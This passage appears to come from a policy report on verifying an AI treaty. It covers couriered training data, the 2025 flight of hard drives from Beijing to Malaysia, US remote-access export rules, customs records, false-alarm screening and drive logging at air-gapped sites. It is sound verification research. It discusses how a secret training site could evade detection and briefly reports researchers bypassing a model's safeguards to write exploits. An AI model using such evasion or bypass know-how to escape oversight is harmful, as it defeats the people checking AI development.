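| 3 | In | Better text for the end of pretraining | 1 | 8 TB | 1 |
| 4 | In | Environments, tools and a stored copy of the web | 1 | 100 TB | 4 |
| 5–8 | In | New problems and examples | 4 | 4 TB | 4 |
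| 1–12 | Out | Logs and test results | 12 | 1.2 TB | 12 |
| 8, 10, 12 | Out | Final weights, three versions | 3 | 4.7 TB | 3 |
| Total | | | 33 | 379 TB | 44 |

The 44 drives would weigh about 31 kilograms, and most of them would be nearly empty. With large SSDs, the first shipment would need two drives instead of nine. A courier could move all the data in 12 monthly visits, delivering one load and collecting another each time. Spread over the year, the traffic averages 96 megabits per second, about what an ordinary home internet connection can carry. These figures exclude spare parts, which might well require more deliveries than the data.

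Off-site backups affect the total most. A full checkpoint every week for 26 weeks would add 26 drives and 728 TB, nearly twice as much data as everything else in the schedule.

Training at several sites would add far more trips. If four sites shared the pretraining and one acted as the hub, a daily exchange would require six deliveries of 5.6 TB a day, or 360 deliveries and about 2,000 TB over the 60 days. Twenty sites would require 38 deliveries a day.

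## The engineers who flew training data to Malaysia in 2025

In early March 2025, four engineers from a Chinese AI company flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each carrying 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held data for training a model, and the company had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center. Huang and Lin (2025) reported the trip that June in a Wall Street Journal article, *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*. Nearly everything publicly known about the trip comes from that article, which doesn't name the company or the data center.

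The United States has restricted exports of the best AI chips to China since 2022, and by 2025 smuggling them in had become harder. Some Chinese companies therefore took their data to American chips in Southeast Asia and the Middle East. These engineers flew because they thought sending so much data over the internet could take months.

### Eight weeks of preparation

The flight from Beijing takes about six hours, but people involved said that planning took months. Engineers in China spent more than eight weeks improving the data sets and adjusting the training program, because they knew that major changes would be hard once the data had left the country. The company would have had to do some of this work anyway, but the rest was needed because it could not easily send corrections later, as would also be true with an air-gapped site.

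By June the engineers were back in China with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters. If 300 GB of this was 16-bit weights, the model had about 150 billion parameters, but Huang and Lin don't give the precision or the share of the files that were weights. A connection of 100 megabits per second could have sent 300 GB in less than seven hours, so speed was hardly a reason to carry the results home.

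The company had already turned to the same data center in July 2024, through a subsidiary in Singapore, and its engineers brought drives that year too.

### How much data the drives held

Huang and Lin write that the drives contained 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* later took this as the amount on each of the 60 drives, for a total of 4.8 petabytes. By June 16, TechRadar had run a headline about "massive petabyte data transfers", which is listed in the coverage under the OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad*.

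The sentence in the Journal allows three readings, if one is generous. The last three columns show how long each amount would take to send over a link running at full speed:

| Reading | Total | Per drive | 100 Mb/s | 1 Gb/s | 10 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 TB in all | 80 TB | 1.3 TB | 74 days | 7 days | 18 hours |
| 80 TB per suitcase | 320 TB | 5.3 TB | 296 days | 30 days | 3 days |
| 80 TB per drive | 4.8 PB | 80 TB | 12 years | 444 days | 44 days |

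The petabyte figure is almost certainly a mistake, because no hard drive held 80 TB in March 2025. Even in 2026, the largest that Seagate ships in volume holds 44 TB. Solid-state drives could just about have held that much, since Solidigm had announced a 122 TB model four months before the trip. But the two reporters wrote "hard drives", and they would probably have mentioned it if the company had sixty of the largest SSDs in the world.

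Both of the other readings fit ordinary drives, since shops had sold 2 TB and 8 TB hard drives for years by 2025. The plainest reading of the sentence is 80 TB in all, because "the drives" follows a description of all four engineers and their luggage. The main objection is that 60 drives seem far too many for 80 TB, which would have fit on four 24 TB drives.

There are decent reasons to use more drives than necessary, though. The engineers may have brought a second copy of everything, which would put 2.7 TB on each drive. Using more drives also makes copying faster if they all run at once. At 150 MB/s, a typical speed for a portable hard drive, copying 1.3 TB from each drive takes two and a half hours. Four drives with 20 TB each would take about 37 hours, and the company would be paying for 300 servers during that time. The company may also have used drives it already owned.

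The remark about months of internet transfer is compatible with each of the three sizes, since nobody has reported what connection the company could get. Sending 80 TB takes about two and a half months at 100 Mb/s, a believable rate for a long international connection out of China. On a 10 Gb/s link, only the 4.8 PB would take more than a month. Tom's Hardware also gives a second reason for flying, that the engineers wanted to avoid attracting attention online. Huang and Lin mention only speed.

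The best estimate of the shipment's size is 80 TB, though 320 TB is possible but unlikely. Eighty terabytes is about three-fifths the size of DeepSeek-V4's corpus as plain text, or about 36,000 hours of high-definition video at an ordinary streaming rate. The shipment was therefore a normal size for a serious training project, and the petabyte figure makes such shipments seem much bulkier than they need to be.

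### What became visible, and to whom

Four parts of the operation left something that a person outside the engineering team could have noticed:

| Trace | Who could have seen it at the time | How it reached the public |
|---|---|---|
| Months of planning | Company staff | People involved talked to reporters |
| Rental of about 300 servers | The data center and possibly its suppliers | Probably the same people |
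| Company registered in Kuala Lumpur | Anyone who searched the register | A corporate registry document |
| 60 drives in luggage | Airport and customs staff | Probably the same people |

The registry document is the only written record that Huang and Lin cite for the company's arrangements. It lists three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as the parent. Companies with local directors and offshore parents are common, so the entry would have given a reader no reason to suspect a link to a Chinese AI developer until someone explained whose company it was.

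The new company was a response to stricter audits by Nvidia and its vendors of who was using their chips. In late 2024 the data center asked its Chinese customer to work through a Malaysian entity, which both thought might draw less scrutiny. The audits therefore led two companies to reorganize their business, but the article does not report that an auditor identified the customer.

Officials could have found the data itself only by inspecting the luggage. In 2024 the drives traveled in one piece of luggage, and in 2025 the engineers split them among four suitcases because they worried about raising suspicion at Malaysian customs. Huang and Lin do not report that officers stopped anyone on either trip. An officer who opened a suitcase would have seen 15 hard drives, an unusual number, but would have had to read the files to know what was on them.

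Journalists found out about this operation after people involved in it talked, and there is no sign that a government detected it. Thea Kendler, who ran export controls at the US Commerce Department under President Biden, told the Journal that officials had consistently worried about Chinese companies using American chips remotely. That does not mean anyone in Washington knew about this trip, though an intelligence service might have known and kept quiet.

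The case also provides little evidence of how often such trips come to light. Huang and Lin write that several companies were turning to carrying data abroad, but they give details of only one company's trips. If insiders at the other companies never spoke to a reporter, their shipments would be missing from the record, however many there were.

### A commercial data center, not a secret one

The Malaysian site was a business that rented out servers. It wasn't secret, and nothing suggests that it was air-gapped. The engineers carried the data to avoid a slow transfer, and they could presumably have used the building's internet connection for everything else, such as downloading a missing software library. The trip is good evidence that a developer can deliver a training corpus by hand, but not that a site can do without a network for months or that anyone could keep such a site hidden.

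A verifier would still have cared about it. The article does not name the chip, but AI servers usually hold eight, so 300 servers would have about 2,400 chips. If they were H100s doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second each, they would reach the proposed superintelligence treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in 12 days:

10^24 ÷ (2,400 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.04 million seconds

Such a cluster would draw about 3 megawatts. Data centers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia had nearly 2,000 megawatts of capacity at the time, according to an estimate by the real-estate company Jones Lang LaSalle that Huang and Lin cite. Anyone trying to find this customer by its electricity use would have been looking for a draw equal to about 0.15 percent of that capacity.

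Under the proposed treaty, however, the verifier would not have had to search for the chips, because the operator would have had to declare them. The treaty would require monitoring of any hardware equivalent to 16 H100s, and the data center would have had about 150 times that. Inspectors could then have asked what the chips were doing. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, the risk at a site like this is that a known data center does large undeclared work (Subgoal 2.A). Devices that fingerprint the site's network traffic would have missed the 80 TB because it arrived on carried drives, but an inspector in the building could still have seen that 2,400 chips were busy.

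### Malaysia's inquiry

The press coverage led Malaysia's trade ministry to open an inquiry within a week. On June 18, 2025, the ministry said it was checking with other agencies whether anyone had broken Malaysian law, according to *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025), a story in Fortune from the news agency AFP.

The ministry had few laws it could apply. It said that servers with Nvidia's AI chips were not controlled goods under Malaysian law and that data centers were free to make their own commercial decisions. It also said that circumventing export controls was illegal, and offered to help any government monitor trade in sensitive goods. In its statement, the ministry addressed hardware and cited no rule against renting servers to a foreign company or bringing in files for the servers to process.

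China's foreign ministry replied that the government requires Chinese companies to obey local law wherever they operate and opposes pressure on other countries to limit cooperation with China. A verifier in a similar position would have needed cooperation from two governments, neither of which had accepted that any wrongdoing had occurred.

### The US rule of November 2026

American law was not much clearer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, decided in 2009 that supplying computing power over the cloud was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. Until November 2026, US export controls did not stop data centers from giving remote access to customers in countries that could not freely buy the chips, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a summary by the law firm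 Wiley. BIS had warned American companies in May 2025 to prevent customers from using US chips to train Chinese models, but Huang and Lin note that layers of middlemen left it unclear whether anyone was violating the rules.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its position in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19. An exporter now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows the data center will provide a significant amount of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. If a data center takes on such a customer later, its owner or operator needs a license. The requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use.

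Whether the rule covers customers who bring their data in person depends on how "remote" is interpreted. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the target as remote computing arrangements in third countries. The rule's summary refers to data centers that "remotely supply" computing power. A customer's lawyer could argue that an engineer who plugs in a drive in the server room is not using the data center remotely.

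That argument looks weak against the fuller description of the license requirement, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refers to "direct or indirect access" and to computing power that a data center provides "to or for" a company. The requirement depends on who benefits and how much computing power they use, and it sets no condition on how the data arrives. BIS also describes remote access as "including" connected cloud computing, which implies that there are other kinds. A company in Beijing that trains a model on chips in Malaysia is using them remotely even if its employees carry the files there. The rule most likely applies to a repeat of the 2025 trip, though BIS has not said so explicitly.

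The requirement depends more on the size of the computing job than on how the data is transported. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it starts above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each.

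The company's 300 servers would have had a combined TPP of 38 million with H100s, three times the threshold. With A100s, an older Nvidia chip rated at 4,992, the total would have been 11.98 million, just under the threshold. The threshold is nearly 50 times the level at which the proposed treaty would start monitoring hardware. At the rate assumed above, 760 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in 38 days, so a customer could stay within the American rule and still break the treaty.

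Registering a company in Kuala Lumpur would not have exempted the customer from the rule, because coverage depends on the ultimate parent. BIS had already taken the same approach to chip sales. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) reports that in May 2026 BIS confirmed that the older license requirement covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. But the requirement depends on what the parties know. An exporter who checked only the Malaysian register would have found an offshore holding company. The data center could not have claimed ignorance, because it had dealt with the Chinese company before and had itself asked for the Malaysian entity. The rule requires data centers to check for indirect Chinese ownership because they are the party most likely to know about it.

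A network connection does matter in one part of the rule. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS adds up the computing power of "linked" data centers, meaning sites networked to share resources and work as a unit. The definition includes digital links but isn't limited to them, so it is unclear whether two sites that exchange data only on drives would count as linked. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and could settle this by adding up all the computing power a customer uses, however the sites are connected.

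Such trips may also be becoming less necessary. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* changed the policy on licenses to sell Nvidia's H200 to China from presumed denial to case-by-case review. A Chinese developer that can buy H200s at home has less need to fly its data abroad, although it might still do so for better chips.

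### Malaysia's response to the rule

The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries, except for companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent. On November 18, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centers should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that the government planned to notify 117 approved data center projects once Washington formally communicated its requirements.

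Johari also asked the United States to clarify what the rule means for data center services to third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). The company in the 2025 case was such a third party. Reports of server rental for Chinese customers have continued since then. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor. By December 1, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim had accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

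Malaysia has started another review, this time with help from customs. *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) describes it as a review of chips that enter the country and are then illegally re-exported, so it does not cover hard drives full of training data.

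## Traces left by couriers, freight and customs

A verifier that cannot enter a site has to look for the drives on their way there, and what it can find depends first on whether they cross a border. A drive shipped within a country has no customs declaration. The journey may still leave other records, such as a courier's delivery log, but a government that is hiding a training site can order the courier to withhold them. That government also runs the customs service, so the records at its own border are no more trustworthy.

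Customs evidence is therefore useful mainly when drives enter or leave a foreign state that has no reason to protect the project. A large country with its own chips and engineers may never need to move drives across a border, since its companies can collect foreign web pages over the internet. Engineers have a reason to carry drives across a border when the chips are abroad, as they were for those who flew to Malaysia. Drives might also cross a border if several states shared a project, or if someone hand-delivered a finished model to an ally.

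### What border records contain

A crossing normally creates records in both countries, and a verifier with access to one set can compare it with the other. Economists do this with national totals, which they call mirror statistics. But the totals seldom match even when everyone is honest, partly because importers usually count freight and insurance in the value and exporters don't. The 44 drives in the one-year schedule for a model like Kimi K3 would cost $44,000 at $1,000 each, which would disappear in the ordinary mismatch. Records of individual shipments and travelers are more promising:

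| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Customs declaration | Type of goods, quantity, weight, value, importer | What the drives hold |
| Advance cargo data | Sender, recipient, description and weight, before the plane leaves | Whether the description is true |
| Air waybill and manifest | Flight, route, number of packages | Where the drives go after delivery |
| Passenger records | Who flew, when, with whom and who paid | What the luggage contained |
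| Baggage X-ray | Shapes and materials | What the drives hold |
| Device search | The files, if the officer can read them | Everything, if the owner encrypted them |

A customs declaration identifies the type of goods by a tariff code. Nearly all countries base their codes on the Harmonized System, whose first six digits have the same meaning in every country that uses it. Hard drives normally come under 8471.70, which covers storage units for computers. Flash storage such as SSDs usually comes under 8523.51, and magnetic tape under 8523.29. Heading 8523 applies to tape and flash storage "whether or not recorded", so a blank tape has the same code as one full of model weights.

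The declared value is hardly more informative. A 1984 international decision lets customs services value a tape that carries data at the price of the tape alone. The decision doesn't cover semiconductor devices, but even for those, an importer has no market price to add for a corpus made from public web pages. A drive with the only copy of a model that cost a billion dollars to train could therefore have the same declared value as an empty one.

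Advance cargo data exists because terrorists in Yemen hid explosives in printer cartridges in October 2010 and sent them to the United States by air freight. The United States now requires airlines and express carriers to send it six details before a package is loaded onto a plane: the sender's name and address, the recipient's name and address, a description of the cargo, the quantity, the weight and the waybill number. The European Union collects similar data. Analysts compare these details with what they know about senders and recipients, which helps if the sender or recipient is already under suspicion. But a research company that sends a few kilograms of hard drives to a data center would look normal.

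Passengers leave records in airline booking data, which many governments collect and which can show the same three people making the same trip every month. X-ray operators check luggage for weapons and explosives, and they can't tell what data a suitcase of hard drives holds.

### Reading the drives

Only a search of the drive can reveal its contents, and US border officers have unusually wide search powers. Their rules for searching electronic devices expressly include disks, drives and tapes. An officer can look through a device by hand without any particular suspicion. Connecting equipment to copy or analyze the contents requires reasonable suspicion of a crime or a national security concern, plus a senior manager's approval. In the 2024 fiscal year, officers searched the devices of about 47,000 travelers out of more than 420 million, or roughly one in 9,000.

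Copying a full drive takes hours, but an officer can open a few files to see what kind of data it holds. Unencrypted weights are easy to recognize because the files normally list the names and dimensions of the model's layers. A text corpus is harder to interpret, because a huge collection of cleaned web pages might be for training a model, building a search engine or studying linguistics.

Encryption defeats this kind of search, and companies routinely encrypt drives, so an encrypted drive is hardly suspicious. A customs officer can ask a traveler for the password and, in some countries, hold the device if the traveler refuses, but freight arrives with no one present to ask.

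### The false-alarm problem

Drive makers ship roughly 120 million hard drives and several hundred million SSDs a year. Most cross at least one border, since a few Asian countries assemble nearly all of them. If the total is 400 million, the 44 drives in the schedule are about one in nine million. Similarly, the schedule's 379 TB is about one part in 4.7 million of the capacity that Western Digital and Seagate alone ship in a year at their 2026 rate.

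Most of those drives are new and blank, so a verifier might concentrate on drives that already hold data, but shipments of these are common too. Oil companies ship seismic surveys, film studios ship footage, and astronomers ship telescope recordings. Companies also send backups to storage firms and return faulty drives to the manufacturer.

A verifier could try to pick out the suspicious shipments with a screening rule, such as one that looks for large drives going to little-known companies near big power supplies. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a shipment it flags is really for a secret site:

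P(site | alarm) = P(alarm | site) × P(site) ÷ [P(alarm | site) × P(site) + P(alarm | other) × P(other)]

Here P(site) is the share of all shipments that are for the secret site, and P(other) is the share that aren't. P(alarm | site) is the chance that the rule flags a shipment that is for the site, and P(alarm | other) is the chance that it flags one that isn't.

Suppose a country receives a million consignments of drives a year and 12 of them are for a secret site, one for each monthly courier visit in the schedule. Suppose also that the rule is very good. It flags 90 percent of the site's consignments and only 1 percent of the others. These numbers are invented, but they are generous to the verifier:

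| | Consignments | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| For the secret site | 12 | about 11 |
| For anyone else | 999,988 | about 10,000 |

The formula gives

0.9 × 0.000012 ÷ (0.9 × 0.000012 + 0.01 × 0.999988) ≈ 0.0011

so only about one alarm in 930 is real. For half of the alarms to be real, the rule could flag no more than one innocent consignment in about 93,000. And all this assumes that the country has a secret site. If the chance of that is only 5 percent, the expected share of real alarms falls to about one in 18,500.

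About six officers could work through ten thousand alarms in a year if each alarm took one officer an hour to settle. Doctors screening for rare diseases handle the same problem by giving everyone who tests positive a second, more accurate test, but the verifier has no such test for drives. An officer who opens a package finds the declared drives and, if they are encrypted, learns nothing new.

The same rule is far more useful when the verifier already has another reason to suspect a particular company. Suppose an informant correctly names a company that receives 200 consignments of drives a year, including the 12 for the secret site. The rule then produces about 11 real alarms and two false ones, so 85 percent of its alarms are real. Freight records are therefore a reasonable way to check an existing suspicion, even though they are poor for discovering a secret site.

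### The servers that Malaysia seized

Customs officers have had more success with AI chips. On October 15, 2026, officers at Malaysia's main airport inspected a shipment in the free trade zone and found 30 servers with advanced AI chips, worth about $12.2 million. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of AI chips* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the sender had declared them as electric components. The servers were being shipped from one Asian country to another without the permit that Malaysia requires.

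In June, officers had found 72 servers in the same zone. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reports that they were declared as "computer components". The airport's customs director linked the October shipment to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including the one in June.

The servers were easier to catch than drives would have been, partly because they were much bigger. A typical server with eight AI chips weighs about 130 kilograms, so thirty weigh nearly four tonnes, while a whole text corpus fits on one SSD. More importantly, the servers themselves were the contraband, so once an officer opened the crates, anyone who knew hardware could see that the declaration was false. A box of training data would be accurately declared as "hard drives".

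Malaysia did not control AI servers when its trade ministry looked into the drives from Beijing. Later in 2025, under pressure from the United States, it introduced the permit for American AI chips, which gave customs officers legal grounds to stop the shipments. Malaysia has no equivalent permit for training data.

The syndicate's earlier attempts may have led officers to watch for its shipments by October. If so, they had only a few consignments to check, like the verifier with an informant. The seizures also gave investigators people to question. According to Fortune, they have called in a Malaysian company that helped with the October shipment. The seizures don't show how many servers got through.

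A shipment of thirty servers is a significant find for a verifier. With eight chips per server, it would contain 240 chips. If those were as powerful as H100s, the shipment would be 15 times the amount at which the proposed superintelligence treaty would start to monitor hardware. A training site needs many such shipments before it can use a corpus.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, accordingly recommend using customs data to track chips, manufacturing equipment and raw materials, and do not propose using it to look for training data. They suggest watching for a surge in a region's chip imports beyond what its declared data centers need. Their precedent is Blue Lantern, a US program that checks, before and after shipment, whether exported weapons go to the buyer named in the license. Tracking imports would miss chips that a state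 makes itself.

### Export controls on weights

The permit requirement for servers may not apply to model weights on a drive. The United States has tried to control model weights twice in the past two years, but neither attempt lasted.

The first was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which required a license to export the weights of the most advanced models. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, most companies had until May 15 of that year to comply. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* says the rule exempted models trained with less than 10^26 operations, models whose weights were already public, and closed models weaker than the best public ones. A pretraining run like the one in the schedule, at 2 × 10^25 operations, would have been exempt because it used only a fifth of the threshold.

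On May 13, 2025, two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced it and repealed it in November 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access to chips. Morrison Foerster notes that the repeal also removed 4E091, the entry for model weights in the US list of controlled goods. Other export laws still apply to weights, including the sanctions on particular companies and countries.

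The second attempt came on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before exporting or transferring Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, or giving any foreign national access to them. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available to fewer customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known case in which the US government used export controls on a particular frontier model.

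According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the order followed a report that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities and write exploits for them. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that other public models could find the same flaws. But the company had only about 90 minutes to comply and could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

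Two weeks later the department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and some trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, according to Miller's Fox Business report *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). The controls had lasted 18 days. In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for new releases and report malicious activity. The department reserved the right to reimpose the requirement, and Spencer Fane notes that it gave no criteria for this.

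Lawyers disagreed mainly about whether an American company exports a model by letting a foreigner use it online. The Bureau had long advised that remote use of software, as in cloud computing, was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who types a question and gets an answer never sees the weights, so the company has released no technology. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* observes that export controls are designed around items that move between countries, while the weights of hosted models stay on servers in the United States.

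Weights on a drive are a much simpler case because an item moves. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* notes that the Bureau has long regarded physically shipping software out of the country as an export. Harvard Law Review concedes that giving someone access to the weights themselves is probably a release of technology. An engineer who had flown out of the United States with Mythos 5's weights on June 20 without a license would have been in far more legal trouble than a user in Canada who asked the model a question. But a customs officer would have noticed the weights only by chance or after a tip.

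Under US law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. Nothing crosses a border, so customs has no record of it, and investigators have to rely on witnesses and the company's own files.

A license requirement would help a verifier even if officers seldom found anything. Companies would have to apply for permission and keep records, and an undeclared transfer would be an offense. Prosecutors could then question the people involved, and employees who knew about the transfer would have a clear violation to report. Without the requirement, someone who sees a colleague pack a drive of weights for a flight abroad may have no reason to think anything is wrong.

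### Proposals to control training data

No government appears to license training data as such. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, argues that the US government has concentrated on chips and ignored the American companies that build specialized data for AI developers, such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor. Some of that data goes to Chinese laboratories, and Dagher wants the government to use existing law to stop the sales.

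Controls of this kind would affect only a small part of the data a training site takes in, about 4 TB in the schedule for a model like Kimi K3. A seller would normally send that much over the internet, where customs officers would never see it. The controls would work mainly through the seller, whose contracts and invoices name the customer. Much of the large corpus comes from public web archives and open datasets, and governments could hardly forbid their export when anyone can already download them.

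Some existing laws restrict data exports whether or not the data will train a model. China requires a security review before companies send abroad what it classifies as important data. Since April 2025 the US Justice Department has restricted bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive personal data to China and five other countries. A verifier might occasionally learn something from the applications companies file under these laws, but only about shipments the companies chose to declare.

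### The courier who led to Osama bin Laden

Every shipment also involves people, who can know more than the freight records show. The best-known search to succeed through a courier was the one for al-Qaeda leader Osama bin Laden, whose hideout had no telephone or internet connection.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, CIA officers heard from prisoners and other sources about a courier bin Laden trusted, known as Abu Ahmed al-Kuwaiti. US officials later said that they had learned his real name by about 2007, and that by about 2009 they knew which areas of Pakistan he and his brother worked in. In August 2010 they traced the brothers to a large walled compound in Abbottabad. US special forces raided it on May 2, 2011, and killed bin Laden.

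Bin Laden had communicated much as an air-gapped site does. The Associated Press reported after the raid that he wrote messages on a computer with no internet connection and saved them to a flash drive. A courier took the drive to a distant internet café, pasted the messages into emails, copied the replies onto the drive and brought it back. The system was slow, but it kept the US government from finding him through his communications for about five years in that house. It also relied on repeated trips to the house by a courier whom the CIA could identify.

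The CIA started its search with that man, not with a list of Pakistani houses that had no internet connection. The courier narrowed the search from a country of about 180 million people to one address, as the informant did in the false-alarm calculation. Once analysts had the address, ordinary details became significant. The compound was about eight times as large as the neighboring homes, its residents burned their trash instead of putting it out for collection, and the property had no telephone line despite being worth about a million dollars.

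Bin Laden needed very few helpers at that house, while a large cluster needs technicians, guards, electricians and suppliers, each of whom knows something. That helps the verifier, but a courier who delivers drives once a month doesn't have to know what they are for. The CIA also spent much of a decade on its search, longer than a verifier could wait if a training run takes 60 days. If developers split the work among several sites that exchanged weights every day, they would need more couriers to make hundreds of deliveries instead of a monthly visit, and each trip would be another chance for someone to notice a pattern or decide to talk.

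Governments can encourage people to talk. Wasil and colleagues propose rewards, anonymous reporting channels and legal protection for insiders who report violations of an AI agreement. Their model is the US program for reporting securities fraud, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties. In one case, three people shared $83 million for revealing how Merrill Lynch had misused its customers' money. A state hiding a site could stop the staff there from contacting anyone, so Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular interviews in person. The state would have to agree to these interviews, and it would be much more likely to allow them at declared sites than at a site it denies having.

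Nuclear inspectors have learned how much depends on such information. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how international inspections at first concentrated on the facilities that states declared, and repeatedly failed to detect hidden ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. States then strengthened the system. Inspectors now look for secret facilities and investigate sites identified in tips from national intelligence agencies, which have spies and satellites.

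According to Baker, the strongest version of the nuclear verification system has had no known major failures, though some may have gone undiscovered. This record is encouraging for verifiers of AI agreements, but they may have less evidence to find. Nuclear inspectors can look for traces of uranium and specialized equipment at a suspected site, while someone who intercepts a courier on the way to a training site may find only an encrypted drive.

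### Whether a missing link is suspicious

The lack of an internet connection at Osama bin Laden's compound in Abbottabad was odd only because the owners could easily have afforded one. Fewer than one in ten people in Pakistan used the internet in 2011, so for most houses the lack of a connection was no sign of guilt. Even at the compound, it fell well short of proof. After months of surveillance, the officials and analysts who advised President Obama still put the chance that bin Laden was there at anywhere from about 40 to 95 percent.

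The same reasoning applies to a data center. A warehouse without a fiber connection is unremarkable, but a building with no visible network connection is more unusual if it uses as much electricity as a town and gives off the heat of tens of thousands of chips, because most data centers earn their money by serving people elsewhere.

A secret site stands out more when fewer innocent data centers also lack a visible outside connection. Suppose a country has 200 data centers large enough to matter, and one is a secret training site with an air gap. If the verifier can also find no outside connection at 10 of the other 199, the secret site is one of 11 candidates instead of one of 200. That would justify taking new satellite pictures of all 11 or asking the government about them, but not accusing anyone, since ten of the 11 are innocent.

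Isolation would be a weaker signal if it became normal. If 50 of the 199 innocent data centers adopted the air gap in the proposed SL5 security standard, the secret site would be one of 51 isolated sites. A standard meant to protect weights would then make a hidden site harder to pick out, unless the companies that followed it also declared their sites to the verifier.

The example also assumes that the verifier knows which buildings have a connection, which is difficult to establish from outside. Satellite pictures show power lines and cooling equipment, but fiber usually runs underground. The telephone companies know which buildings they serve, but they answer to the same government that may be hiding the site. Failing to detect traffic is weak evidence that a building has no connection, because the traffic could be on a cable that nobody has tapped.

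A cable to a site also doesn't prove that the computers there use it. At Los Alamos and similar places, employees have ordinary office internet in the same complex as the isolated machines. A training site could have telephones, email and a video link for the guards while its cluster had no outside connection. The verifier needs to know whether the cluster itself is connected, and only someone inside the building can determine that.

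## What inspectors inside a site could check

Inspectors inside an air-gapped site could trace the cables to find out whether the cluster has an outside connection. They could also learn a lot from records the site keeps for its own protection. Without a network link, malware gets in and secrets get out mainly on drives, so a careful operator tracks every drive whether or not a treaty requires it.

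### Why isolated sites track their drives

The best-known attack on an isolated site is Stuxnet, malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's control computers had no internet connection, but Stuxnet could spread on USB drives and probably arrived through the plant's contractors. It changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing operators normal readings, and may have destroyed about 1,000 of them before a security company in Belarus discovered Stuxnet in June 2010. The United States and Israel are widely thought to have built it, though neither has admitted it.

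Scanning the drives would not have stopped Stuxnet, because no scanner recognized it yet. Its files also had valid digital signatures, made with keys stolen from two Taiwanese companies. But each copy contained a list of the computers it had passed through, and the security company Symantec used these lists to trace about 12,000 infections back to five organizations in Iran. Engineers can also trace an infection with a site's own log of drives, by looking up which drive brought it in, who carried that drive and which other machines the drive was connected to.

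In November 2008 the US military banned flash drives after they infected a number of its computers, and it allowed limited use again in February 2010 (Garamone 2010). Later that year it emerged that an army analyst, Chelsea Manning, had copied hundreds of thousands of documents from SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for secret material. That November the military ordered SIPRNet users to disable writing to removable media. According to an army notice about the order, *Protection of Classified Information on DoD SIPRNet*, unauthorized transfers "routinely occur" on classified networks. A verifier who finds a gap in a site's log should therefore consider carelessness before suspecting a treaty violation.

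### The records a well-run site creates

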